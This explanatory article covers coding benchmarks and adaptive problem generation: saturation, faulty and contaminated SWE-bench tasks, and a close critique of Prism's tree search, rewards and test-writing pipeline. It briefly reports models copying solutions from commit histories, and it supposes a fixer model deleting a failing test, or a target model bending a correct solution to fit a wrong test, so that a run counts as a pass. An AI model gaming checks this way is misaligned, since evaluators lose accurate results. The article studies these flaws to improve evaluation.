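# Adaptive generation of coding problems to find where a language model fails

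## What fixed coding benchmarks measure and what they miss

A coding benchmark is a collection of programming problems with an automatic method of grading the answers. Researchers and AI companies use coding benchmarks to measure how well a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both) can write programs. Most are fixed, meaning that their makers choose the problems in advance and give the same ones to every model, which produces a score for a known list of problems. Some evaluators have begun to try adaptive generation, which searches for the kinds of problem that the model being tested, called the target model, gets wrong. A second language model writes new problems during the evaluation, based on the target model's earlier results.

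### How a program gets a score

A typical problem consists of a written statement, a reference solution (a program known to be correct) and a set of unit tests, small programs that run a candidate solution on chosen inputs and check its outputs. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) gives a small example. The task is to write a Python generator, `running_sum`, that takes a list of numbers and yields their running sum one value at a time, on request. The first test checks that the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 yields 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. The second passes in an empty list and checks that the first request for a value triggers Python's signal that nothing is left. The third checks the running sum of a list that includes some negative numbers.

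Suppose a model writes a function that computes all the sums correctly but returns them as an ordinary list. The function passes both arithmetic tests but fails the empty-list test, because an ordinary list does not support requests for its next value. The whole program then counts as a failure under the usual measure, pass@1, which is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) uses pass@1 in this form.

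A model can write a different program each time it is given the same problem, so evaluators sometimes take several attempts. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) gives the general measure, pass@k, which is the chance that k programs drawn from the n a model wrote for a problem include at least one correct one. If c of the n programs are correct, pass@k for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems. With ten programs of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@3 is about 0.71.

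Benchmarks built from real software work in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, and AI companies came to report their scores on it routinely when they released new models. For each task, the model receives the project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to that code. The patch succeeds if the hidden tests that failed on the old code now pass and those that passed before still do.

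### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from 2021, saturated some time ago. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker et al., 2025), a review of 273 benchmarks, reports that recent models score close to 100% on it. By December 2025, top models were close to saturating other benchmarks too, including SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, according to *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai et al., 2025).

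Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now also close to the maximum. The September 1 leaderboard in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and seven systems between 95.0% and 97.0%, a range of ten tasks out of 500. If one treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so the order of those seven systems means little. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

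OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and later gave up on it after finding faults in many of its tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests were so narrow that they rejected working patches. In one case, they import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a patch that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task describes a single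 bug, but its tests also check fixes for two more.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later that year, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

These audits matter for any method that searches for failures. The 138 tasks were those a strong model kept failing, and more than half of them were flawed. Selecting problems that a model fails also selects problems with bad tests, and the better the model, the larger the share of bad tests among the problems it still fails. Tests also err by being too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grading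 and would not have merged many of them (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code).

### Contamination

The top leaderboard scores are hard to reconcile with the February audit. A system that scores 97.0% fails 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty ones, the system passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The reviewers may have been too strict on some tasks. Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data.

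OpenAI found plenty of evidence that models had seen some of the tasks before. In one task from the Django web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details that only a model with prior exposure could supply. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier.

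An error in HumanEval illustrates the same point. One of its problems gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, but the correct answer is 8. When Koohestani and colleagues asked ChatGPT the question in 2023, it also answered 15.

Recitation shows that a model has seen a problem, but not how much that exposure raises its score. Chen and colleagues measured this directly by training small models on leaked benchmark problems. For Llama-3.2-1B, pass@3 on the fixed benchmark rose from 0.22 to 0.82. On rewritten versions of the same problems, which kept the algorithm but changed the story, a corresponding measure fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The model had learned the answers and, if anything, become slightly worse at the task. This exposure was extreme, because a benchmark makes up only a tiny fraction of ordinary training data. The result is therefore better evidence of what contamination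 can do than of what it has done to any commercial model.

A model can copy a solution without having been trained on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### One average, uneven ability

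Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are two of three systems tied at 79.6% on the Vals AI leaderboard. On the 194 tasks that human annotators expected to take an engineer less than 15 minutes, Gemini is slightly ahead, with 87% against 84%. On the 42 tasks expected to take one to four hours, Claude solves 76% and Gemini 50%. The exact size of this gap deserves some caution, because it amounts to eleven tasks and a search through 88 systems will turn up some striking pair. Still, the tied overall scores would not help a buyer choose between the two models for long tasks.

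A benchmark's average score reflects the mix of problems its makers happened to collect, and that mix is often lopsided. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django alone supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks and that around 90% of the tasks are fixes an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. There are so few longer tasks that they barely affect the total score.

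Older benchmarks were even narrower. In *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five graduate students assigned each problem in HumanEval, and in an equal-sized sample from a similar benchmark, MBPP, to one of 38 programming concepts, such as recursion or sorting. Five basic concepts accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs and linked lists, did not appear, and the students rated more than 80% of the problems easy. Allowing only one label per problem somewhat exaggerates these absences, because a problem can involve a concept that isn't its main point. Even so, a model that could not handle graphs would have lost few if any points on these problems.

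### Looking for failures inside a fixed set

Nothing prevents the makers of a fixed benchmark from reporting by concept, and CodeEval does so. It has 602 hand-written problems in 24 categories, each problem with one of three difficulty levels, and Brahman and Mahoor ran 15 models on it. GPT-4.1 came first with 90.5% overall. Its score was 100% on sorting and slicing and 73.9% on concurrency, the writing of programs that do several things at once. (These figures are not strict pass@1, because CodeEval gives partial credit. The `running_sum` program that returned a list would earn two thirds of a point.)

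Category scores are imprecise because each is based on few problems. CodeEval has 22 problems on concurrency, and GPT-4.1's score on them has a 95% margin of 16.6 points either way, which puts the upper end of the range at 90.5%, the same as the model's overall average. The perfect score on sorting is also uncertain, since a model that failed one such problem in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Concurrency was also among the lowest categories for most of the other models. That is better evidence of a real weakness than any single score, though a category with unusually strict tests would produce the same pattern. Halving the margin would require writing enough new concurrency problems to have about four times as many.

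Another approach is to study the tasks that models fail. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. All six failed the same 114 tasks. Only three of these came from HumanEval and MBPP, while 35 came from LiveCodeBench and 76 from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 tasks that rely heavily on external code libraries. The researchers first checked whether failures were linked to the complexity of the reference solution, measured by features such as branches, function calls and length. The link was moderate in LiveCodeBench and weak in the other three benchmarks.

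The researchers read the failed programs and sorted the errors into four failure modes, or kinds of error that recur across many problems. Flawed or incomplete algorithms were the most common, followed by what the researchers call wrong problem mapping, in which a model mistakes an unfamiliar task for a familiar one. For example, one HumanEval problem asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, and all six models treated it as the standard exercise of checking that brackets balance. The other two failure modes were incorrect output formatting and mishandled edge cases.

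Some failures on BigCodeBench-Hard again came from the tasks themselves, because many prompts leave out details that the tests require, such as the column names of an output file. Llama-3.3-70B had the most failures on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute this to Llama following the prompts literally, while stronger models used sensible conventions that the tests did not accept.

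A study like this can find failures only among problems that someone has already collected. Recursion, for instance, was extremely rare in the solutions of all four benchmarks, so the 114 tasks provide very little evidence about it. When a pattern appears in a handful of tasks, a fixed set has no more tasks of the same kind to check it against.

### Three designs and what each one estimates

Let p be the chance that the target model solves a given problem at the first try. A fixed benchmark estimates the average of p over a stated list of problems. Every model faces the same problems, so a difference between two scores cannot arise because one model got easier ones. Anyone can repeat the measurement if the surrounding software also stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much care this takes. The research organization gives its test set-up version numbers, excludes 16 tasks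 that do not run reliably on its machines, and re-tested key models after an upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

People can also check a fixed set of problems both before and after it is used. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers helped screen the tasks, with three reviewers on each. They missed many faulty tasks, but because the tasks did not change, Brand and Denain could later re-examine them and estimate an error rate of 5% to 10%, and OpenAI could examine them again with more reviewers and arrive at a higher rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Problems written afresh for each evaluation, and seen by no one, would not get this repeated checking.

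LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems from programming contests, regardless of how models perform on them. It records each problem's release date, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model's performance dropped sharply on LeetCode contest problems released after August 2023, and that GPT-4o's dropped on those released since November 2023, its stated training cutoff. Thousands of contest participants work through each problem and tend to expose unclear statements. However, evaluators are limited to the problems that contest organizers choose to set.

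DyCodeEval rewrites existing problems. One language-model agent proposes a setting, such as banking or healthcare, and another decides what each input represents in that setting. A third rewrites the statement to fit, and a fourth compares the new version with the original and sends it back if the two do not match. For example, an exercise in splitting a string into words becomes a step in a recommendation system that processes users' posts. Because the algorithm stays the same, the original reference solution should still be correct, so the evaluator does not need to produce a new one that might be wrong. The quality of the rewriting model matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of sampled problems that remained consistent with their originals fell from 95% to 83%. Scores varied little across ten complete regenerations of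 the benchmark.

Refreshing and rewriting are both good defenses against contamination. But they still estimate an average of p, now over a population of problems defined by a description (recent contest problems, or restatements of HumanEval) rather than a list. If HumanEval contains no graph problems, rewriting its problems won't add any.

Adaptive generation aims to identify the kinds of problems for which p is low, rather than to estimate an average. Prism (2025), for example, searches combinations of concepts and difficulty levels and writes more problems where the target model has been doing badly. The overall pass rate from such a search has no clear meaning by itself, because it depends on how the search distributes its problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of sorting problems and 50% of concurrency problems. It would score 70% on a test divided equally between the two, but 58% if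 a search found the weakness and made four fifths of its problems about concurrency. The score would be lower still if the search found the weakness sooner. Two target models would also receive different problems, which makes it hard to say which of them is better. The advantage of the search is that it can test a model on 200 problems of a kind for which a hand-written benchmark has 22, or none, provided that those problems are sound and that the search focuses on the right kinds.

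## How the tree is built and where it branches next

The preprint *Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025) introduced the Prism method and tested it on five models. The journal version, *PrismBench* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2026), covered eight models, listed the settings and changed several formulas. In both versions, the program keeps a tree of problem types and uses the target model's scores to decide where to look next.

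### Nodes and branches

Each node in the tree is a pair (c, d), where c is a non-empty subset of ten programming concepts and d is one of five difficulty levels, which makes 5,115 possible nodes. The concepts are loops, conditionals, functions, data structures, algorithms, error handling, recursion (a function that calls itself), sorting, searching and dynamic programming (breaking a problem into overlapping parts and solving each part only once). The difficulty levels run from very easy to very hard.

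Each node stands for a kind of problem, and each visit to it produces a new problem of that kind. For example, one problem from the node for very easy conditionals and functions asks for a function that takes a whole number and returns "Even" or "Odd". Two results from the same node can therefore differ both because the problems differ and because the target model does not write the same program every time.

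The tree starts with nodes that cover all ten concepts at the lowest level. From there it can branch in two ways. With probability p_e, the program merges a node's concepts with those of another node. Otherwise it keeps the concepts and raises the difficulty. Majdinasab and colleagues give the example of a very easy node for functions and dynamic programming. It could lead to a very easy node that adds conditionals, or to a medium node with the same two concepts. (The second branch skips the easy level, so a branch need not climb one level at a time.)

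A merged node has more than one parent, so the structure is strictly a graph rather than a tree. For example, dynamic programming with recursion is a child of both the dynamic programming node and the recursion node. It is linked to both so that a result on the combination can count toward each concept. But a failure also counts against both, even if the model handled the recursion correctly and only got the dynamic programming wrong. To tell which concept caused the failure, the search needs results from other nodes that contain one concept without the other.

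Both kinds of branch lead to problems meant to be harder or to involve more concepts. If the search skips a level and the model fails at the harder node, no branch leads back down to the skipped level. The search can only return to easier nodes it has already created.

Majdinasab and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads to each new state, and rewards. Here the states are the nodes, and an action is a move to a child. A move to a chosen child always succeeds, so only the reward is random.

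TreeEval (Li, Lan and Yang, 2024) structured an evaluation as a tree before Prism did. It used a strong language model as an examiner, which asked questions on a topic and planned each new question based on the session so far. TreeEval also used a language model to judge the answers, whereas Prism computes its rewards from the results of running the target model's programs.

### One round of the search

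The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play games such as Go. A game has too many continuations to examine them all, so the method builds only part of the tree of possible positions, mostly exploring moves that have done well so far. It repeats four steps: it walks down the existing tree to a promising position (selection), adds a new position below it (expansion), plays the game out from there, often with random moves (simulation), and records the result in every position along the path (backpropagation).

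Prism keeps the four steps but changes the third, simulation, to one complete evaluation. Language models write a problem, tests and a solution, and the program runs the code. If the solution fails, the target model gets up to three chances to repair it. If it still fails, a "fixer" makes a last attempt using the full history. In these experiments, the fixer was also the target model.

An evaluation is slow and costs money, whereas a game program can play out a random game in a fraction of a second and run thousands of simulations per move. In Prism, one evaluation takes at least three calls to a language model, and the average node used six calls over the whole run, so it had at most two evaluations. The formulas below come from settings with large visit counts, and several of their weaknesses matter more when counts are this small.

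### How a result changes the node values

Each node has a value v, a running score. After an evaluation with reward r, the program updates it as follows:

v = v_prev + α(r − v_prev)

Here v_prev is the value before the evaluation, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the way the value moves toward the new reward. With α = 0.1, the value would move a tenth of the way. This update, a standard reinforcement learning technique called temporal-difference learning, produces a weighted average of past rewards in which older results count for less.

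Majdinasab and colleagues chose this update so that a single lucky or unlucky evaluation would not dominate a node's value, but they set α to 0.9, which has almost the opposite effect. The latest result has a weight of 90%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 0.9%. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a model has succeeded at a node so often that its value is 1, one failure lowers the value to 0.1. With α = 0.1, the value would fall only to 0.9.

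The reward also travels upward. For an ancestor at distance k from the evaluated node, the 2026 version has

v = v_prev + γᵏ · r

where γ, the discount factor, is 0.9. A parent receives 90% of the reward and a grandparent 81%. Unlike the first formula, this one has no term that pulls the value back toward the latest reward. It adds each new reward to what is already there, so an ancestor's value is a running total.

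The value then determines whether the tree can grow at that point. The program expands a node only if

v ≥ θ and depth ≤ d_max

where θ is a threshold and d_max a depth limit. In the first phase θ is 0.4 and d_max is 5. In the second they are 0.6 and 10. A node at the limit can still have children, so the trees can be one level deeper than these numbers suggest, and the published trees do reach depth 11.

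This example shows how the rules interact, using invented rewards between 0 and 1, starting values of zero, and the settings from the first phase. Node A is recursion at "very easy" difficulty, B is recursion at "easy", and C combines recursion with sorting at "easy". C therefore has a second parent, sorting at "easy", which is not shown in the table.

| Step | Evaluated node | Reward | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
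|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.54 | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.63 | – |
| 3 | C | 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 4 | C | 0.7 | 1.90 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| 5 | B | 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The model solves the first problem, and A's value rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the program can expand A, and it adds B by raising the difficulty. The model solves B's problem too. B now has a value of 0.63, and A receives another 0.9 × 0.7. The program then merges B with sorting to make C. The model does badly on C, whose value of 0.18 is below the threshold, so the branch stops there. When the program visits C again, it gives the model a new problem. The model solves it, and C's value rises to 0.65, which reopens the branch.

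The updates in steps 3 and 5 of the table look wrong. In step 3, a poor result raised the values of A and B, because any positive reward, however low, adds to an ancestor's total. In step 5, the program evaluated B directly, and a single bad result removed most of the total B had accumulated from its child. B fell from 1.44 to 0.23 and can no longer expand.

The order of the results also matters. With the same five rewards but steps 4 and 5 swapped, B would have dropped to 0.17 and then gained 0.63 from C's success, ending at 0.80, well above the threshold.

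### Choosing where to go next

To choose the next node, the program starts at the root and moves from parent to child. At each step it takes the child with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the child's estimated value plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the program has visited that child. The bonus favors children the program has rarely visited, because they might turn out to be better than the one with the highest estimated value.

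The usual formula is called UCB1. *MCTS-Reasoning*, a specification of tree search for reasoning tasks, gives it in this form:

UCB1 = average value + C · √(ln N(parent) / N(node))

N is the number of visits, ln is the natural logarithm, and the constant C sets the weight of the bonus. An unvisited node has an infinite score, so the program tries every child once before comparing them.

Prism uses a modified formula because its nodes can have several parents:

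UCB1(n) = v(n)/N(n) + C · √(ln(sum of N over all parents) / N(n))

The published value of C is 1.414, or √2, which comes from the theory of UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. In an ordinary tree, all the children of a node share the same parent count, so their bonuses differ only by how often the program has tried each child. Here the program adds up the visits of all a child's parents, so an extra parent raises the bonus. If two children have five visits each, and one has a single parent visited 20 times while the other has that parent and another visited 30 times, the first gets a bonus of 1.09 and the second 1.25. The search therefore favors combinations of concepts even when the results give no reason to. This may be useful in a search for difficult problems, but it will also affect which concepts end up with the most nodes.

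The first term of the formula is a more serious problem. Prism's v(n) is already an average of the rewards at that node, and both versions divide it by the number of visits again. Suppose C is 1.4, the parent has 20 visits, and the program has to choose between two nodes, the first with a value of 0.9 after six visits and the second with a value of 0.3 after five.

For the first node, the formula gives 0.9/6 + 1.4 × √(ln 20/6) = 0.150 + 0.989 = 1.139. For the second, it gives 0.3/5 + 1.4 × √(ln 20/5) = 0.060 + 1.084 = 1.144. The second node scores higher, though its value is only a third as high. Without the extra division, the scores are 1.889 and 1.384, so the first node scores higher. In the second phase, a high value means that the target model keeps failing, so the printed formula would send the search away from the weakness it had just found.

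The effect persists with more visits. If the same two values stay fixed while the program splits 100 visits between the nodes, the better node receives about 89 of them with the undivided value. With the printed formula it receives about 51, barely more than if the program had alternated. Dividing by the visit count shrinks the value so quickly that the choice depends almost entirely on the bonus, which is higher for whichever node has had fewer visits.

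Dividing a node's value by its visit count makes sense if the value is a total. Many programs for Monte Carlo tree search store the total reward at each node, and the division then gives the average that UCB1 requires. Prism's rule for ancestors also produces a total. After step 4 in the example above, B has a value of 1.44 from one visit of its own and two through C. If all three count as visits, 1.44/3 = 0.48 is the average of the amounts B received. But C's value of 0.65 is already an average over its own two visits, so dividing it by two again gives a meaningless number. Because the two update rules store different quantities under the same symbol, no single selection formula can suit both. Prism could fix this by storing totals everywhere and dividing them, or by storing averages everywhere and not dividing.

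Prism does not always follow these scores. It uses an ε-greedy policy, which sometimes picks a child at random. In the preprint, Majdinasab and colleagues write that random choice has a small probability and that a higher ε means more randomness, but the formula reverses this, giving a random choice probability 1 − ε and the best-scoring child probability ε. The 2026 version corrects the formula so that ε is the probability of a random choice, though its overview diagram still has the old arrangement. It sets ε to 0.2 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second. With ε = 0.2, four out of five choices would be random under the preprint's formula.

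Even with the corrected setting, the search is less directed than it sounds, because the program chooses again at every level. If it makes four choices on the way down at ε = 0.2, all four follow the scores with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the second phase, at ε = 0.1, the probability for a path of nine choices is 39%. The program takes the preferred path more often than these figures, because a random draw can also land on the best child.

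The two versions also differ in their separate rule for selecting starting nodes. In the preprint, a node's chance of selection rises as its value falls, which spreads out the early visits. The formula in the 2026 version makes the chance proportional to the value if all the starting nodes have positive values, and equal for every starting node otherwise. The text of that version still describes a rule based on the inverse. For three nodes with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the proportional rule gives chances of 50%, 33% and 17%. An inverse rule gives about 18%, 27% and 55%, so the node where the model did worst would receive most of the visits.

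### Three phases and three uses of the score

Prism runs this search in three phases, and the reward changes between the first and the second. In the first phase, called capability mapping, the target model earns more for solving harder problems:

R₁ = b · w(d) + p

Here b is a base score for success, w(d) is a weight that increases with the difficulty level, and p is a penalty made up of four parts:

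p = (share of tests failed × P_failure) + (share of errors × P_error) + ((attempts − 1) × P_attempt) + (P_fixer if the fixer stepped in)

An error means the code crashed while running, rather than returning a wrong answer. In the 2026 version, the four weights are 2 for failures, 3 for errors, 1 for each extra attempt and 5 for the fixer. The formula adds these positive weights, so taken literally, it would reward a model more for failing. The penalties must be subtracted for the phase to work as described.

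The fixer has the largest weight. If a model fails on its first attempt and all three repairs, and the fixer then produces a program that passes, the penalty is 3 + 5 = 8. If the fixer also fails and every test returns a wrong answer, the penalty is 10. Apart from the base score, this late success therefore scores nearly the same as a complete failure. That is defensible if the aim is to find problems that a model cannot solve without help. It also means that a node's value cannot be read as a pass rate, since a model that always succeeds on its fourth attempt and one that succeeds at once half the time could have similar values.

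The search for failures begins by rewarding success because a node can branch only when its value is above the threshold. If a high value meant failure from the outset, a strong model that solved all the very easy starting problems would leave every node with a low value, and the tree would never grow. The model's weaknesses lie among harder problems and combinations, which the search can reach only by growing the tree. Rewarding success makes the tree grow wherever the model succeeds, up to the point where the model begins to fail. The next phase starts from the nodes where growth stopped.

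This approach also saves effort on weak models. If a model cannot write a very easy recursive function, the program does not create nodes for very hard recursion, where testing would reveal little. The smallest model in the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, ended the first phase with about 60 nodes, while GPT-4o had more than 150.

The drawback is that a false failure can close off a region of the tree. Suppose a faulty test rejects a correct answer at a very easy sorting node, and the node's value falls below 0.4. Nothing grows from that node until the program returns to it and the model gets a better result. Majdinasab and colleagues argue that the search corrects such mistakes by itself, because an unexpected result changes the node's value sharply, which steers the search back to try a new problem there.

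Nothing in the first-phase formulas makes the program return to a node because its result was surprising. UCB1 uses the node's value and the visit counts, but not the size of the last change or the spread of the results. An unexpected failure lowers the value and so makes another visit less likely. The program may still return because the bonus grows as other nodes receive visits, or because of a random choice.

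Self-correction is more plausible in the second phase, challenge discovery, because there the reward works in the opposite direction:

R₂ = λ(1 − share of tests passed) + η · attempts + β · (1 if the fixer stepped in, otherwise 0)

λ, η and β set the weight of each part. A node now scores high when the model fails tests, needs repeated attempts or relies on the fixer. A false failure raises the value, which makes the program more likely to return, at least if the selection formula uses the value properly. If the model then passes a new problem at that node, the high learning rate removes most of the false signal at once. The same speed is a disadvantage when the weakness is real. A model that fails 70% of a certain kind of problem will pass the next one three times out of ten, and a single pass is enough to make the node look almost harmless.

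Because the reward has changed direction, a value of 0.9 means strong performance in the first phase and consistent failure in the second. The 2026 version keeps these values separate by adding the phase to the definition of a node, so the same concepts and difficulty level count as a different node in each phase. Having many nodes for sorting suggests that the model is good at sorting if they are from the first phase, but that it is not if they are from the second, so a count over the whole tree mixes evidence of strength and weakness.

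The second phase starts from the first phase's low-value nodes and expands those where the model fails. Since branches only add concepts or raise the difficulty, a failure on medium recursion leads to hard recursion, or to medium recursion combined with another concept. The model will probably fail there too, which confirms that the region is difficult but gives little information about where the difficulty begins. A search for that point would concentrate on nodes where the model succeeds about half the time. Majdinasab and colleagues write that their method samples more where outcomes are uncertain, but neither phase's reward does this, since the first is highest when the model always succeeds and the second when it always fails. The bonus in UCB1 does respond to uncertainty, but only the uncertainty that comes from few visits.

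In the third phase, comprehensive evaluation, the program stops searching. It takes every node from the second phase with a value above 0.5 and creates five variations of it, with the same concepts and difficulty level but different problems. This is meant to distinguish failures specific to one problem from failures on that whole kind of problem. The reward formula is the same as in the second phase. Other language models also analyze the tests, errors and solutions, but their comments don't affect the rewards.

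This last phase protects most directly against the unstable values of the first two, because it tests each selected node on five new problems, which can reveal that the node was selected by mistake. It can't catch weak nodes that were never selected. If the model happened to pass its most recent problem at a node where it is truly weak, the node's value may be below 0.5. The node then gets no variations, and the mistake remains in the results.

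The paper does not give all the numbers needed to repeat a search. Its table of settings omits the base score b, the difficulty weights w(d), the three weights in the second reward and the probability p_e of merging concepts. Majdinasab and colleagues call the thresholds normalized, which implies that the program rescales the values at some point. Rescaling would be necessary because a first-phase penalty can reach 10, while the threshold is 0.4 and the standard choice of C assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The formulas do not include this step.

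The code is public and may well differ from the printed formulas, including the one that divides by the visit count twice. The PrismBench README outlines the three phases, and the settings are in separate configuration files. According to the README, the main version of the code has been updated, and the code for reproducing the paper is in a separate branch. That branch is the one to compare with the formulas, since a later correction would not change how the published trees grew.

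### When a phase ends

The program moves from the first phase to the second, and from the second to the third, once the node values have settled. Majdinasab and colleagues define this by the condition

|v_(t+k) − v_t| < δ for k = 1, …, K

where v_t is a node's value after attempt t. (They use ε for the limit, the same letter as for random choice.) The value has to stay within δ of where it was for K further attempts, and the phase ends when this holds for all nodes. In the 2026 version K is 5, and δ is 0.3 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second.

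At a learning rate of 0.9, meeting this condition does not show that the estimate is reliable. In a simplified case where the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a change of result moves the value by more than 0.8, so the value stays within either limit only if the next five results all match the last one. For a model that solves half the problems at a node, the chance of this from any given point is 1 in 32, or about 3%. When it happens, the value has settled close to 0 or 1, even though the true rate is 0.5. A smaller learning rate, or one that shrinks as visits accumulate, would let the value approach the true rate.

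Most nodes cannot have been tested this way, because the condition needs six evaluations and the average node had at most two. The 2026 version also describes a looser rule, in which the program checks only the changes in the nodes it has sampled, over five consecutive checks. This fits the number of calls much better. Under this rule, a phase can end once the sampled values have changed little over those checks, while many nodes still have a value based on a single problem.

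## How each problem is written, tested and graded

When a node's value is based on a single problem, that value is only as reliable as the problem and its tests. In Prism, language models write both, and the search uses the result without a person checking either.

### From statement to grade

Majdinasab and colleagues print in full the very easy problem mentioned earlier, "Even or Odd", in which a function must return one of those two words. GPT-4o-mini, the problem writer in the preprint's experiments, received the node's two concepts and difficulty level and drafted a statement in the style of LeetCode, a website of programming practice problems. The statement limits the input to whole numbers between minus one billion and one billion and gives 4 and 7 as examples.

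The statement ends with a paragraph on how the problem relates to its concepts, which explains that the solution checks the remainder after division by 2. The target model also receives this paragraph, so it is told the method. That hardly matters here, but in a hard problem such a paragraph could reveal the algorithm that the target model should find.

The target model writes a set of unit tests and, in a separate call, a solution. The problem writer does not supply a reference solution. Each call contains only the problem statement, so the model cannot tailor its solution to the tests. The program then joins the tests and solution into one file, runs it and counts the passes, failures and errors.

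If any test fails, the target model gets its solution back with the error messages, which include the expected and actual outputs, and tries to repair it. The tests stay the same during these repairs. If tests still fail after the last attempt, the fixer takes over and may change the solution, the tests or both. The evaluation counts as a success if the resulting file runs without failures or errors.

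The published record for "Even or Odd" shows that the first attempt failed and the second passed every test. It is surprising that a language model would fail such a simple problem even once. The record leaves out the code, so the mistake could have been in the function or in a test. Suppose, for illustration, that the two disagreed about capital letters:

| Function returns | Test expects | Result | Correct grade? |
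|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | "Even" | Pass | Yes |
| "even" | "Even" | Fail | Yes |
| "Even" | "even" | Fail | No, the test is wrong |
| "even" | "even" | Pass | No, both are wrong |

Majdinasab and colleagues list case-sensitivity errors among the three most frequent types. For GPT-4o, these errors occurred almost 29 times per run in problems involving dynamic programming.

The last row of the table describes a particular risk when one model writes both parts. Writing them in separate calls prevents copying, but a model that misreads a statement once is likely to misread it the same way again.

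Repairs can also break a correct solution to satisfy a wrong test. In the third row, the error message shows that the test expected "even", so the target model can change a correct function to return that. The program then records a success for a function that no longer matches the problem statement. The fixer could correct the test, which would be the right repair, but it could also delete the test, and the program would still record a success. The second-phase reward rises with the number of attempts and the use of the fixer, so a faulty test makes a node look harder even when the evaluation ends in a pass.

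Majdinasab and colleagues chose this arrangement to measure whether a model can understand a task, test its own work and correct its mistakes, as a programmer would. On that view, a faulty test is a failure of the target model. This makes sense as a measure of the whole process, but it makes the results for individual concepts hard to interpret. A low success rate on sorting could mean that the model cannot write code that sorts, or that it cannot give the correct sorted list for a test. The arrangement also favors models that write few, easy tests, because their solutions pass more easily. The software lets evaluators assign each role to any model, so they could remove this advantage by having one model write the tests for all target models.

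### GPT-4o's faulty tests

Majdinasab and colleagues found in their preprint that many of GPT-4o's failures came from the tests it wrote. It often gave them inconsistent inputs or wrong expected outputs, especially where a test compared numbers or text, so correct solutions failed. Faulty tests were most frequent for problems that combined algorithms, conditionals, data structures and error handling, and for those that combined functions, recursion, searching and sorting. These two combinations also had the most errors, and the search had created many nodes for them.

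GPT-4o's results on very easy problems also suggest faulty tests. It solved only 83% of them despite repeated attempts, and the fixer intervened an average of 4.67 times per run at a level with about 15 nodes. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute the frequent interventions to the small sample and a few difficult cases. But GPT-4o should rarely fail several times in a row on problems like "Even or Odd", so bad tests seem a likelier explanation than a lack of skill.

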